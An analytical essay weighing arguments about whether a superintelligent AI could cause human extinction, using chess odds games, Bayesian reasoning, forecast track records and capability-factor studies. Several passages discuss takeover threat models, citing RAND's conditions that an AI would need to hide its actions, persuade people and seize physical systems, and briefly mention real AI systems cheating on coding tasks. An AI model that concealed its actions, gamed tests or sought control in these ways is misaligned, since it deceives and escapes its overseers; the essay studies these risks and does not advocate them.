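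Vingean uncertainty is being unsure of an agent's actions while being confident of where they lead. This can seem puzzling, because the result of a chess game, for example, follows entirely from the moves, yet an observer can be surer of the result than of the moves. Yudkowsky, who wrote about the puzzle in *Expected Creative Surprises*, illustrates it with a thought experiment. An observer watching Deep Blue gives each of 20 legal moves a 5% chance. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using the observer's probabilities. The observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs on every turn, but the observer expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes a bizarre move, the observer suspects that the move has a benefit they missed, whereas they expect the same move by RandomBlue to end the game sooner.

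The example of RandomBlue, a chess program that picks its moves at random, shows that unpredictability alone is no basis for a forecast. A broken program can be as hard to predict as a champion, so an AI's inscrutability is not a sign that it will succeed. Observers are confident in Deep Blue because they know it chooses moves for their consequences, even though they can't trace those consequences themselves.

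In another essay, *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asks what it means to believe that Kasparov is a better chess player than some ordinary grandmaster. A weak player trying to guess their moves would make the same guess for both, but the belief changes which player they should expect to win when the two play each other. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that belief in an unpredictable agent's skill is empty, but it also means that results are the main evidence an outsider has.

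Popper's argument is much weaker here too, because people can predict that someone will make a discovery without predicting what it will be. A publisher can expect a novelist to finish a book without knowing the plot, although that confidence depends on the novelist having finished books before.

### From past results to odds

Chess players use the Elo rating system to turn past results into forecasts. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

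E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

An Elo gap of 400 points gives the higher-rated player an expected score of about 0.91, a gap of 800 gives 0.99, and a gap of 1,200 gives 0.999. Each extra 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

According to *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, Stockfish has a rating of about 3,700, while the human record is 2,882. This makes it about a 110 to 1 favourite against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. The same essay argues that Stockfish doesn't evaluate every position better than every human. A reader of *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, posted an example in which Stockfish 14 evaluated the position as an easy win for Black, although a fairly weak player could see that Black had no way to make progress. Such gaps rarely help human opponents, because they first have to reach a position where the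 gaps matter. An AI with uneven capabilities could likewise win a contest without being better at every part of it.

For very large rating gaps, the formula is only an extrapolation. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal estimates their own rating at about 1,100, for which the formula gives a chance of about 1 in 1.3 million against Stockfish 14. Nobody has played enough games to check that figure, and titotal thinks the real chance is lower, about the same as the chance of finding a bug in the program by accident.

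More importantly, the rating system calculates *D* from the results of past games, not from a direct measure of intelligence. No superintelligence has ever fought humanity, so there are no results from which to calculate a gap. Anyone who compares the two sides to players 1,200 points apart has made up that number, and the prediction depends entirely on it.

### What the forecast about Stockfish relies on

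People can be confident that the chess engine Stockfish will win because it has a long record of results, its goal is known, the rules are fixed and both sides start with the same pieces. An AI acting in the world might lack all of these conditions, or might not need them to succeed.

A short track record can mislead even an expert. In March 2016 AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, won its first three games against the champion Lee Sedol. *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* (2016) focused on how the games looked close to human players until AlphaGo won. AlphaGo then lost the fourth game, and Yudkowsky added a note that the manner of the loss had at least partly invalidated the piece. He was right about who was stronger, since AlphaGo won the match 4–1, but three games were too few for him to judge what superhuman play was like. AI now has a track record in many separate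 fields, but it has none in causing mass harm while people try to prevent it.

We know Stockfish's goal because its programmers wrote it. Peter Kuhn and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that we can't rely on this for the AI systems people now build. They consider three things a goal might be. If it is a summary of what the system tends to do, as when we say that rabbits want carrots because they eat them, then people must predict the behaviour to know the goal. If it is something the system learned in training, people may be wrong about what it learned. They imagine a robot that has learned to find a red square in a maze. Released into the world with some red paint, it starts painting the floor, because it had learned to like red floors. If the goal is something engineers wire in directly, knowing it would solve the problem, but they think such AI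 is a technological fantasy.

Defenders of the threat argument can avoid this problem by assuming premise 4, but then they are only claiming what an AI would achieve *if* it aimed at mass harm. That is weaker than a forecast that Stockfish will win tonight, because everyone already knows that Stockfish will play to win.

Fixed rules help Stockfish. Its human opponent isn't allowed to switch it off or ask friends for help. Its developers can also test every change over huge numbers of games with clear results, while an AI cannot practise ending civilisation. But titotal thinks that the secrets, betrayals and new technology of the real world favour the cleverer side. A reader of the LessWrong discussion added that chess players take turns, whereas a fast enough AI in the real world might make a thousand moves for every human one. The absence of fixed rules could therefore help either side,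 and chess doesn't show which it would help more.

### Games in which the engine starts with less

Lee argues that an AI that turned on humanity without a powerful backer would start with far fewer resources than its opponents. In chess odds games, the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. These games are the best available measure of how far skill can make up for missing resources.

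titotal tried them against Stockfish 14. With an extra queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. The method was to avoid bad blunders and exchange pieces at every opportunity. In the usual scoring, a full set of pieces other than the king is worth 39 points and a set without a queen is worth 30, a lead of 30%. Once both sides have exchanged their bishops and knights the score is 27 to 18, a lead of 50%, and the engine has fewer pieces with which to set traps. When Stockfish gave up two bishops, titotal won about half the games. When it gave up a rook, titotal lost about 20 in a row before getting a draw, and then needed another 30 to get a win.

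From this, titotal concludes that some imbalances of resources will always be too large for intelligence to overcome. That is surely correct, and it counters a common version of the chess analogy, in which an amateur can never expect to beat a superior opponent. But Stockfish was a poor choice for measuring how large the imbalance has to be. It plans as if its opponent will find the best replies, so when it is losing it doesn't try to set traps that a human would fall into.

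Understanding human mistakes is a separate skill from playing well. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) found that several versions of the chess engine Stockfish chose the same moves as human players only 33% to 41% of the time. Weakening the engine made it lose more games without making it play much like a person. Developers working with Leela Chess Zero, another very strong engine, trained versions of it to play with missing pieces against programs that imitate humans. These versions avoid exchanges and keep the position complicated.

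*Search-contempt* (2025) reports that earlier versions of the Leela odds bots improved as they searched more positions, but only up to a point. Beyond that, they began to play like ordinary strong engines, which are worse at odds chess. A new search method added about 150 Elo points against humans online. An AI at a disadvantage can therefore gain more from a good model of its opponent's weaknesses than from extra calculation.

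Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the bots on his home computers, described two matches they played against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast chess players, in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025) and *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025). More results are in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

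| Leela starts without | Human's time | Human players | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Nakamura, 16 games | 12.5% |
| A knight | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Others in the world top 50, 80 games | 4% |
| A rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Nakamura, 14 games | 32% |
| A rook | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world top 50, 59 games | 25% |
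| A rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Players in Jerusalem with an average rating of 2,166, 31 games | 29% |
| A queen, while the human lacks a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Jeffery Xiong, 34 games | 59% |

In the two larger sets of games with a missing rook, Leela performed like a player rated 2,909 in fast games and 2,321 in slow ones, even though it moved just as quickly in both. Giving the humans more time lowered Leela's performance rating by about 600 points, as much as the difference between a decent club player and a master. A player with a 600-point advantage should score 97% under the Elo formula.

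Of the many titled players who tried the queen-for-knight challenge, only Xiong, an elite grandmaster, finished with a winning score, and he lost more games than he won on his first day. Small amounts of time mattered too. Leela had scored over 86% in the first 300 or so games against the stronger players, so Kaufman gave them an extra second per move. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so a player who won typically got over a minute on top of the original three. Leela's performance fell by more than 100 points, though the players' experience may explain some of the fall.

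The chess programmer Christopher Whittington objected that very fast games prove nothing, because people make silly mistakes in them. Kaufman (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, replied that people can assume the bots are several hundred rating points weaker in long games. He estimates that in slow games, a master rated about 2,400 would break even if Leela played without a rook, and a grandmaster rated about 2,600 would break even if it played without a knight. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin did slightly better than break even in a slow eight-game match against Leela without a knight, winning two games, losing one and drawing five, according to *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*.

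The slow games against Leela were still very hard to win. In Jerusalem, when Leela played without its rook, only players who were at least 97% accurate by the chess site Lichess's measure beat it, and some lost with 90% to 92%. Leela gradually reduced its disadvantage until one serious error by its opponent made the game close.

Online results probably overstate the bots' strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder game, and that many people copy Leela's fast pace and play worse as a result. A large enough handicap also outweighs superior skill. One commenter on the article, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess in their life, beat Leela on about the tenth attempt when it started without its bishops and knights.

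titotal's main point therefore survives, but the estimate of what an extra queen is worth does not. A player rated about 1,100 could nearly always beat Stockfish with an extra queen. In fast games against the specialised Leela, a human needs to be close to international master strength just to break even. Some of that difference is due to the clock, but much of it comes from using an engine designed for the job. Anyone who judged the safe handicap by watching Stockfish would have badly overestimated human chances, and people could make the same mistake about an AI that nobody has trained to win from a weak position.

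Advantages are also worth less to people who don't know how to use them. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimate that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a player near master strength, but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. Humanity has more money, factories and soldiers than any AI, but no experience of using them against one. Xiong could lose all day and come back the next, but a civilisation may not get a second chance, and an AI whose attack failed wouldn't get one either.

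### Humans and other animals

No AI has fought humanity, so defenders also draw on humans' long competition with other animals, which humans have come to dominate. Bostrom observed in *Superintelligence* that the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas. No gorilla could have foreseen rifles, logging or national parks, but one that knew how much cleverer people would become might have predicted that people would end up in charge.

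In this case, greater intelligence did lead to overwhelming power by means the losers could not imagine, but it is a single case, and people picked it after seeing how it ended. Intelligence does not reliably lead to success for animals in general. Chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans are among the most intelligent animals and all of them are endangered, while rats are doing fine. Neanderthals had brains about as big as ours and died out. Our own species has existed for around 300,000 years and spent most of that time as scattered bands of foragers. Defenders can reasonably answer that a superintelligence would skip this long wait because it would start with everything humans have written down, but they would still be relying on one example.

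Power over a species is also different from the ability to destroy it. People have wiped out many large, slow-breeding animals, often without meaning to, but have never got rid of rats or mosquitoes despite trying hard. In 1932 Australian soldiers used machine guns against emus that were damaging farms in Western Australia, and gave up with most of the birds still alive. Humans breed slowly, like the animals that died out, but are as widespread as the pests that survived. They can also recognise a threat, discuss what to do about it, and inspect an AI before releasing it, a chance gorillas never had with humans.

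### Unpredictability is bad news for safety too

The objection from unpredictability also casts doubt on whether AI can be made safe, which makes it less comforting. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that making AI safe means getting acceptable outcomes, such as those in which humanity survives. Nobody can ensure that without predicting what sort of outcomes a system will produce. They consider this prediction problem more fundamental than alignment and suspect that it has no solution.

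Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a 2021 proof by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues that no test can determine, for every possible AI, whether it will hurt people. The proof relies on a result from computer science that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Someone could build an AI that runs any program it receives and starts hurting people if that program stops. A test that worked for every AI could therefore be used to determine whether any program stops, which is impossible. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept the proof but note that it rules out little. By the same reasoning, no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will behave like a calculator, yet people build reliable calculators.

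Their own argument is about deliberation. They assume that no intelligent system can be certain what it will decide until it has thought the matter through, and that a usable safety test would have to be simpler than the system it tests. A sufficiently intelligent system could then run the test on itself and learn the result of its thinking in advance, which contradicts the first assumption. They conclude that no such test can exist.

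The argument is ingenious, but a safety test could establish limits on a system's decisions without predicting them. We can know that the chess engine Stockfish will make a legal move without knowing which move it will make. Similarly, an honest accountant may not know what advice she will give a client next week, but she knows she won't tell the client to steal. Establishing such limits for a superintelligence may be very hard, but the argument doesn't show that it's impossible.

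Arbital similarly concludes from Vinge's principle that whoever approves the design of a more intelligent successor has to do so without knowing exactly what it will perceive, think or do. A company that released a superintelligence would be relying on a forecast about outcomes, just as MIRI does when it predicts disaster. Anyone who rejects all such forecasts therefore has no grounds for calling the release safe. MIRI's reasoning also implies that a forecast of safety could be justified if people knew what the AI was aiming at. MIRI can accept this because it thinks nobody knows how to give an AI the right aims.

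### Skill against resources

The chess analogy does defeat the objection that began all this. People can have good reasons to expect an outcome without knowing how it will come about, so premise 3 isn't unreasonable merely because nobody can name the method. What the analogy can't do is supply those reasons for a contest that nobody has played. A rough extension of the Elo formula makes the difficulty clearer. Let *H* be the number of rating points that the weaker side's extra resources are worth:

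E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(D − H)/400))

If the skill gap (*D*) is 1,200 points and the weaker player's extra resources (*H*) are worth 1,000, the stronger player's expected score is 0.76. If the resources are worth 1,400, it drops to 0.24. Chess players can estimate both *D* and *H* by playing more games, although *H* varies with the time control and the players. Nobody has measured either one for an AI against humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that *D* is so large that *H* hardly matters, while Lee expects *D* to stay small and *H* to be very large.

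A lone king can never deliver checkmate, however skilled the player, even though the formula implies that enough skill overcomes any handicap. A recipe for ruin would be the opposite case, a way to win with almost no pieces, and we can't learn from chess results whether one exists in the real world.

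## What an argument that names no method can prove

People who warn that a superintelligence could kill most of humanity are soon asked how. If they describe a specific scenario, listeners find a step that seems far-fetched or think of a precaution that would prevent it. If they say the method would be one nobody has thought of, listeners object that nothing could prove them wrong. Listeners would raise these objections whether or not the danger was real, so the objections aren't evidence either way.

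### Nielsen's persuasion paradoxes

Nielsen describes three "persuasion paradoxes" that make it hard to argue about extinction from AI. In the first, the strongest argument would be a detailed, convincing account of how it could happen, but publishing that account would make extinction more likely. He once heard an AI investor complain that people who predict doom never describe it in convincing detail. Nielsen understands the frustration but is glad of the vagueness. He thinks it is reasonable to doubt most dangers if nobody can offer a concrete scenario. With extinction from AI, people have a good reason to withhold the details, so the lack of a scenario is weaker evidence against the danger.

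An expert might sincerely decline to name a method because revealing it would be dangerous, but outsiders can't distinguish that expert from one who knows no method, so the refusal gives them no reason to think a method exists. Governments handle a similar problem in weapons research by letting a few vetted specialists check the details in private. That could help here too, but only with methods that people have already worked out.

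The second paradox is that a convincing enough warning changes what people do. If someone in the early 1940s had found a convincing argument that nuclear weapons would set fire to the atmosphere, governments would have been much less likely to build them. Nielsen sees a milder case in climate change. When he wrote in 2023, renewable energy use was typically growing by about 15% a year, much faster than fossil fuel use, partly because people were worried about the climate. If a warning succeeds, the predicted event doesn't happen, and people may later remember the warning as a false alarm.

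The third paradox is that any pathway people can describe in detail does not, by definition, require superhuman intelligence. This is slightly oversimplified, because thinking of a plan and carrying it out take different abilities. Jules Verne described a trip to the Moon in detail in 1865, but engineers needed another century to make one. A human author could describe a plan that only a superintelligence could carry out. But no human author can describe a method that people could not have thought of, which is the kind of method the general superintelligence threat is about.

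Nielsen concludes that the arguments on both sides are weak, and he blames the difficulty of the subject rather than the people arguing. As a teenager he thought time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks, was obviously wrong, but he had to accept it because of the evidence, as physicists had before him. No comparable evidence about AI has made either side change its mind. He suspects many people end up believing what their friends believe.

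### The charge that nobody can test the argument

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the critics' case at length in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, and they begin by noting that their own critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world. They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, offer parables where readers would expect evidence. The book's chapter on why AI would end up with the wrong goals has a fictional dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and over 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company, but almost no research on real systems.

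Barnett and colleagues want a theory that makes predictions about today's weaker systems, so that people can check it before trusting its predictions about stronger ones. They agree that demanding to see a hostile superintelligence would be unreasonable. They call Yudkowsky and Soares's method closer to theology than to science because, in their view, the two failed to predict that AI as capable as today's would be easy to make friendly, and then insisted that their theory had fitted the evidence all along.

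Most of their essay is about what an AI would want (premise 4), but the complaint applies even more strongly to unforeseen methods. Researchers can at least study the goals of existing AI systems, whereas the claim that an undiscovered route to mass harm exists doesn't predict the result of any experiment.

Premise 2 is unfalsifiable partly because of its logical form. Popper, who proposed falsifiability as the test of a scientific theory, recognised that a bare claim of existence always fails it. Someone can prove that white ravens exist by producing one, but no search can completely rule them out. Premise 2 says that something exists, so it would be unfalsifiable however careful its defenders were. Such a claim can still be reasonable. Zoologists keep finding new species of mammal, so they believe that others remain undescribed, even though they can't name one. They would have much less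 reason for confidence if all they could say was that nobody had searched every forest.

The accusation of explaining everything after the fact is more serious. An online appendix to the book lists six kinds of misbehaviour by real AI systems, such as cheating on coding tasks, as just what the theory predicts. Barnett and colleagues reply that the behaviour is distinctly human rather than alien. There is also a general rule about evidence. If *H* is a theory and *E* is something that researchers might observe, then

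P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

A person's belief before seeing a result is a weighted average of what they would believe after each possible result. If misbehaviour would make the theory more likely, good behaviour has to make it less likely. Yudkowsky explained this rule himself in a 2007 essay. He and Soares don't quite break it, because they say only that a chatbot's friendliness is "not very much evidence" when its makers trained it to sound friendly, but they can't treat that friendliness as no evidence at all.

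*Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a point-by-point reply, adds that an AI may not try to take over unless it knows that it could. That is plausible, but it makes it harder to say what would count against the theory. The record has become less reassuring since Barnett and colleagues wrote. In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reported recent examples of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously. It also cited the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control.

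It is fair to demand predictions that people can check before a catastrophe, but critics have to meet that demand too. Suppose one researcher expects a superhuman AI to kill everyone and another expects the same AI to be harmless. If they agree about everything that happens before it arrives, no early observation can favour one over the other. Barnett and colleagues do expect something checkable, a long middle period in which AIs are hard to control but unable to take over, much as a company like Microsoft is, and in which people have time to notice problems and fix them. They also say that the most plausible future risks are those with direct precedents in existing systems, such as flattering users. Relying on precedent in this way is risky, because in 1900 it would have excluded nuclear war.

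### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Scott Alexander thinks many people make the opposite mistake of inferring "it will be fine" from "we can't predict what will happen". He calls this the "safe uncertainty fallacy" in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He was replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody foresaw the effects of printing or fossil fuels, that nobody can foresee the effects of AI, and that society should go ahead with it. Cowen also pointed out that destruction is easier to imagine than a complicated future in which things keep working, so people who dwell on the subject tend to talk themselves into pessimism. This is a good reason to distrust a gripping story of disaster, but it isn't evidence that AI is safe.

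Alexander asks readers to imagine that astronomers have spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. Nobody would conclude that there was nothing to worry about just because they had no idea what would happen. He then considers a stronger version of Cowen's argument, that the danger may be small because humanity has made a hundred major inventions since it took up farming and has survived them all. Alexander answers that about a dozen times in human evolution, a more intelligent species appeared and wiped out the one before it. His history is rough, since some early humans lived alongside their successors for a long time and interbred with them. But he is right that showing which comparison is better takes a separate argument.

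Someone could also count extinction as one of a hundred possible outcomes and give it a 1% chance. But then anyone could make the estimate as small as they liked by inventing more harmless outcomes. Other people treat a danger as zero until someone proves it. Alexander compares them to those who said early in the coronavirus outbreak that there was no evidence of the virus spreading between people, when nobody had yet done a study.

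Alexander overreaches when he adds that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% chance. Humanity might thrive, survive in a bad state or die out. If someone who knew nothing about these outcomes gave each a 50% chance, the probabilities would add up to 150%. Ignorance alone doesn't justify any particular probability, high or low. His own estimate at the time, a 33% chance that AI would cause extinction, must have come from other arguments.

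Pessimists can misuse ignorance too. Nielsen warns that it is easy to confuse "I don't know of a solution" with "there is no solution". He recalls the widespread fear in the 1970s and 1980s that population growth would end in disaster. Urbanisation, birth control and better food production mostly removed the danger, in ways few people had expected.

### Three calculations

The probabilities here are made up to illustrate the reasoning and are not estimates of the real risk.

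Suppose a specified scenario has five steps, and each has a 70% chance of happening if the previous ones do. The chance that all five happen is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Adding steps lowers the chance, but people often judge a detailed scenario more likely because the details make it more vivid. In the early 1980s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations. Forecasters who read that this would happen along with a Soviet invasion of Poland thought it more likely than those who read only about the break, even though two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. Still, the 17% applies only to one exact scenario, and a critic who refutes that scenario hasn't refuted the others.

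The many approaches that MIRI expects a superintelligence to prepare would help it less if they shared a weak point. If ten independent routes each have a 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 18%. If they all depend on getting past the same barrier, and any of them would work once it was gone, that chance is only 2%. The real figure could lie in between. For example, if an AI had a 10% chance of getting past the barrier, and each route then had an independent 20% chance, each route would still have a 2% chance overall, but the chance that at least one worked would be about 9%. A critic can therefore make a strong case without knowing any of the routes, by finding something they all need.

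The third calculation is about silence. Nobody has publicly named a method that would clearly work. Bayes' rule gives the effect this should have on someone's belief in the danger:

odds after = odds before × P(no method named | dangerous) / P(no method named | safe)

In a safe world no method works, so the chance that nobody has named a working one is 100%. In a dangerous world somebody might have named one by now, but probably not if the method was too hard for people to find or too dangerous to publish. Suppose the chance that nobody has named one in a dangerous world is 90%. A person who starts with a 10% belief that the world is dangerous has odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 0.9, the ratio of the two chances, gives 1 to 10, so the belief falls only to about 9%.

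A better search would change this. Suppose experts had searched so thoroughly that in a dangerous world they would have found and revealed a method four times out of five. The ratio would then be 0.2, and the belief would fall to about 2%. Silence is therefore fairly good evidence against simple methods that experts would recognise, but very weak evidence against methods that only a superintelligence could discover. The defenders can't cite silence as a reason for more worry either, because the ratio never rises above 1.

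The calculation also gives no source for the 10%. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts such figures with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who studied parish death records in 1662 and found that about 36 of every 100 children died before they were six. Anyone with the same records could check his sums, but no such records exist for estimating the probability that AI will end humanity. One person quoted by Axios dismissed people's estimates as their "gut feeling".

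### How AI 2027 has fared

The best-known attempt to give a specific story is *AI 2027*, a forecast by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). They say that claims about the future are often frustratingly vague, and they tried to be as concrete and quantitative as possible so that people could check years later who had been right. They drew on about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and wrote two endings, one more hopeful than the other. They presented the forecast as one of many possible futures and planned to give prizes for the best alternatives.

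Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, called it a very effective work of fiction crafted to look like science. The blogger titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, looked at the code behind the forecast of when AI would outdo human programmers. titotal, a computational physicist, found that the model often assumed that the length of the tasks AI could do would keep doubling, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, then all the doublings there could ever be take

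4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The curve therefore reaches infinity in less than four years, wherever it starts. One reader changed the starting point from tasks of 15 minutes to tasks of 15 billionths of a second, and the most likely date for superhuman coding was still mid-2026. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, agreed with some of titotal's criticisms and promised changes.

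A badly justified model can still give a good forecast, and this one has done better than its critics might have expected. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) put progress on measurable predictions at about 65% of the forecast pace and rated most of the other predictions as on schedule. The forecasters had expected the best AI to score 85% on a well-known coding test by mid-2025, and it scored 74.5%. But OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion they had predicted for the leading company.

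By August the estimate had risen. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, calculated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. At 75%, AI would reach a milestone they call Automated Coder in mid-2027, the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. According to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), the forecasters pushed back their own dates for superhuman coding during 2025, but two of them moved to earlier dates in early 2026.

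The forecasters assigned those grades themselves. Todd (2026), an outside judge, calls *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, although he relies on the forecasters' own figure for its overall pace. He also notes that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on world events, had underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public.

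Some of the scenario's predictions were wrong. In the scenario, the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together by mid-2026, but this did not happen. Anyone who required every step to come true would already have rejected the forecast and missed what it got right about the overall direction.

The successful predictions so far are about how capable AI is becoming, so they support premise 1. They are much weaker evidence for the extinction in the darker ending, because a forecaster can be right about coding and revenue and still be wrong about what a superintelligence could do to humanity.

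Lifland and colleagues also clarified in August that their forecasts now assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. This is a sensible way to avoid Nielsen's second paradox, because a forecast of what happens if nobody slows AI down doesn't become false when somebody does. But if governments do slow it down, nobody will ever find out whether the forecast was right.

### RAND's study of extinction

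In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the think tank RAND, describes a 2025 study he carried out with an engineer and a mathematician. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. They tried to disprove it by taking three widely recognised threats to humanity and asking whether an AI could use them to kill everyone. They didn't ask whether an AI would want to, and they didn't count a disaster that left survivors.

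Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that causing human extinction would be immensely difficult for an AI but not impossible, and that none of the scenarios they studied could happen by accident. An AI would need to aim for extinction, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help it and hide its actions, and keep going after society had collapsed. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI that met all four conditions, perhaps without meaning to. He supports research on AI safety but opposes halting development, because people would lose the benefits of AI to avoid a very uncertain catastrophe.

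The Existential Risk Observatory replied a month after the report in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objected that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would restrict itself to the three threats the team had chosen. It also argued that an AI could take control of humanity without killing nearly everyone, and then take as long as it needed to cause extinction. But it accepted that calculations could do little to prove or disprove such a scenario.

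The first objection is right, and Nielsen's third paradox explains why RAND could not have avoided the problem. Its three human analysts could only study methods that humans can describe. Their work is evidence that the known routes to extinction are hard, which should reassure people who feared an easy one. We can learn much less from it about unknown routes, or about catastrophes that kill billions but leave survivors.

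The list of requirements may be more useful than the verdict, because many plans, including ones nobody has described, seem to face the same two barriers of gaining control of physical systems and getting help from people. If so, the routes to catastrophe are not independent, and the total risk is lower than a count of them would suggest. Some routes may avoid these barriers, though. A recipe for ruin, if one exists, would need few physical resources, and an AI whose user supplied the labour wouldn't have to persuade anybody.

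### What each side would have to add

An AI that nobody can predict might destroy humanity or fail completely, so its unpredictability neither proves nor refutes the danger. Defenders need separate evidence for premise 2, and their best evidence is the history of dangerous discoveries. For premise 3, they would have to show that AI can find workable methods that experts missed, and not only in fields like mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. They also need a reason to think an AI could get the materials and human help its plan required.

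Critics need to identify a barrier that stands in the way of every serious route, and give a reason to expect it to last as AI improves. Showing that one scenario fails isn't enough. The need for experiments is a promising candidate for such a barrier because it doesn't depend on the details of any plan, though it doesn't apply to discoveries that only combine known facts.

Both sides could also say in advance what evidence would count against their view. If AI systems began producing new physical technologies that worked after very little testing, people who expect the need for experiments to hold AI back should become more worried. If AI outdid scientists on paper for years but its inventions still took as many trials as human ones, defenders should become less confident that intelligence can replace experiments.

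## How evenly AI abilities rise across domains

Scott Alexander expects AI models to improve at nearly everything together, while Steven Pinker expects any machine to be good at some problems and bad at others. Researchers can now check both claims because hundreds of models have been scored on the same tests. Alexander is largely right about how models compare with each other, since a model that scores higher than others on one test usually does so on other tests too. But the best models of late 2026 are far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, much as Pinker would expect.

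### How to extract a general factor

Researchers begin with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test. This example uses made-up scores, in percent.

| Model | Coding | Mathematics | Loading dishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 60 | 3 |
| B | 60 | 70 | 1 |
| C | 70 | 50 | 2 |
| D | 80 | 80 | 4 |
| E | 90 | 90 | 5 |

They put the columns on a common scale by subtracting each column's average and dividing by its spread. Then they correlate every pair of columns. Here all three correlations come to 0.7. Finally they look for the one weighted sum of the columns that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. Because the three correlations are equal, the weights are equal too, and the sum captures

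(1 + 2 × 0.7) / 3 = 80%

of the variation. Statisticians call this sum the first principal component, and it often serves as the general factor. A related method, factor analysis, sets aside whatever is peculiar to each test and works only with the variation that the tests share.

A general factor of 80% shows which models do better than others, but it doesn't show whether any of them is good, because subtracting the averages removed that information. Model E, the best in the table, still fails to load the dishes 95 times in 100. Models A, B and C also get identical overall scores, even though A is the worst of the three at coding and the best at dishes. Premise 1 requires an AI to beat the best humans in each domain that matters, and a model could have the best score in every column of such a table and still do worse than people in one of them.

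### What the studies of AI models found

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested four hypotheses, fixed in advance, on a July 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The snapshot included 421 model configurations, counting each effort setting of a model separately, but only 96 had scores on all twelve tests. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79, and the first component accounted for 79.4% of the total variation. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variation shared by the tests.

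Earlier studies disagree about the number of factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) reviews two of them. Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors in the scores of 29 models, while David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found one factor in a far larger sample. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) also found a single dominant dimension.

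| Study | Models | Tests | Variation captured by the first dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |

A general factor typically explains 40% to 60% of the variation in human test scores, so a single factor seems to explain even more of the variation among AI models than among people. However, the highest figure for AI models comes from the smallest study, and the methods vary a little.

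Some of the remaining variation is systematic. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the research group Epoch AI found a second dimension of borderline significance. Models that score high on it are good at working as agents but weak at vision and mathematics. Zhu tried to predict the scores on each of four tests of professional or agentic work from the other eleven tests. A single average accounted for 77% of the variation, and three factors accounted for 81%. This small improvement disappeared when Zhu used methods based on decision trees, which fitted the data less well.

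### Why the factor may look bigger than it is

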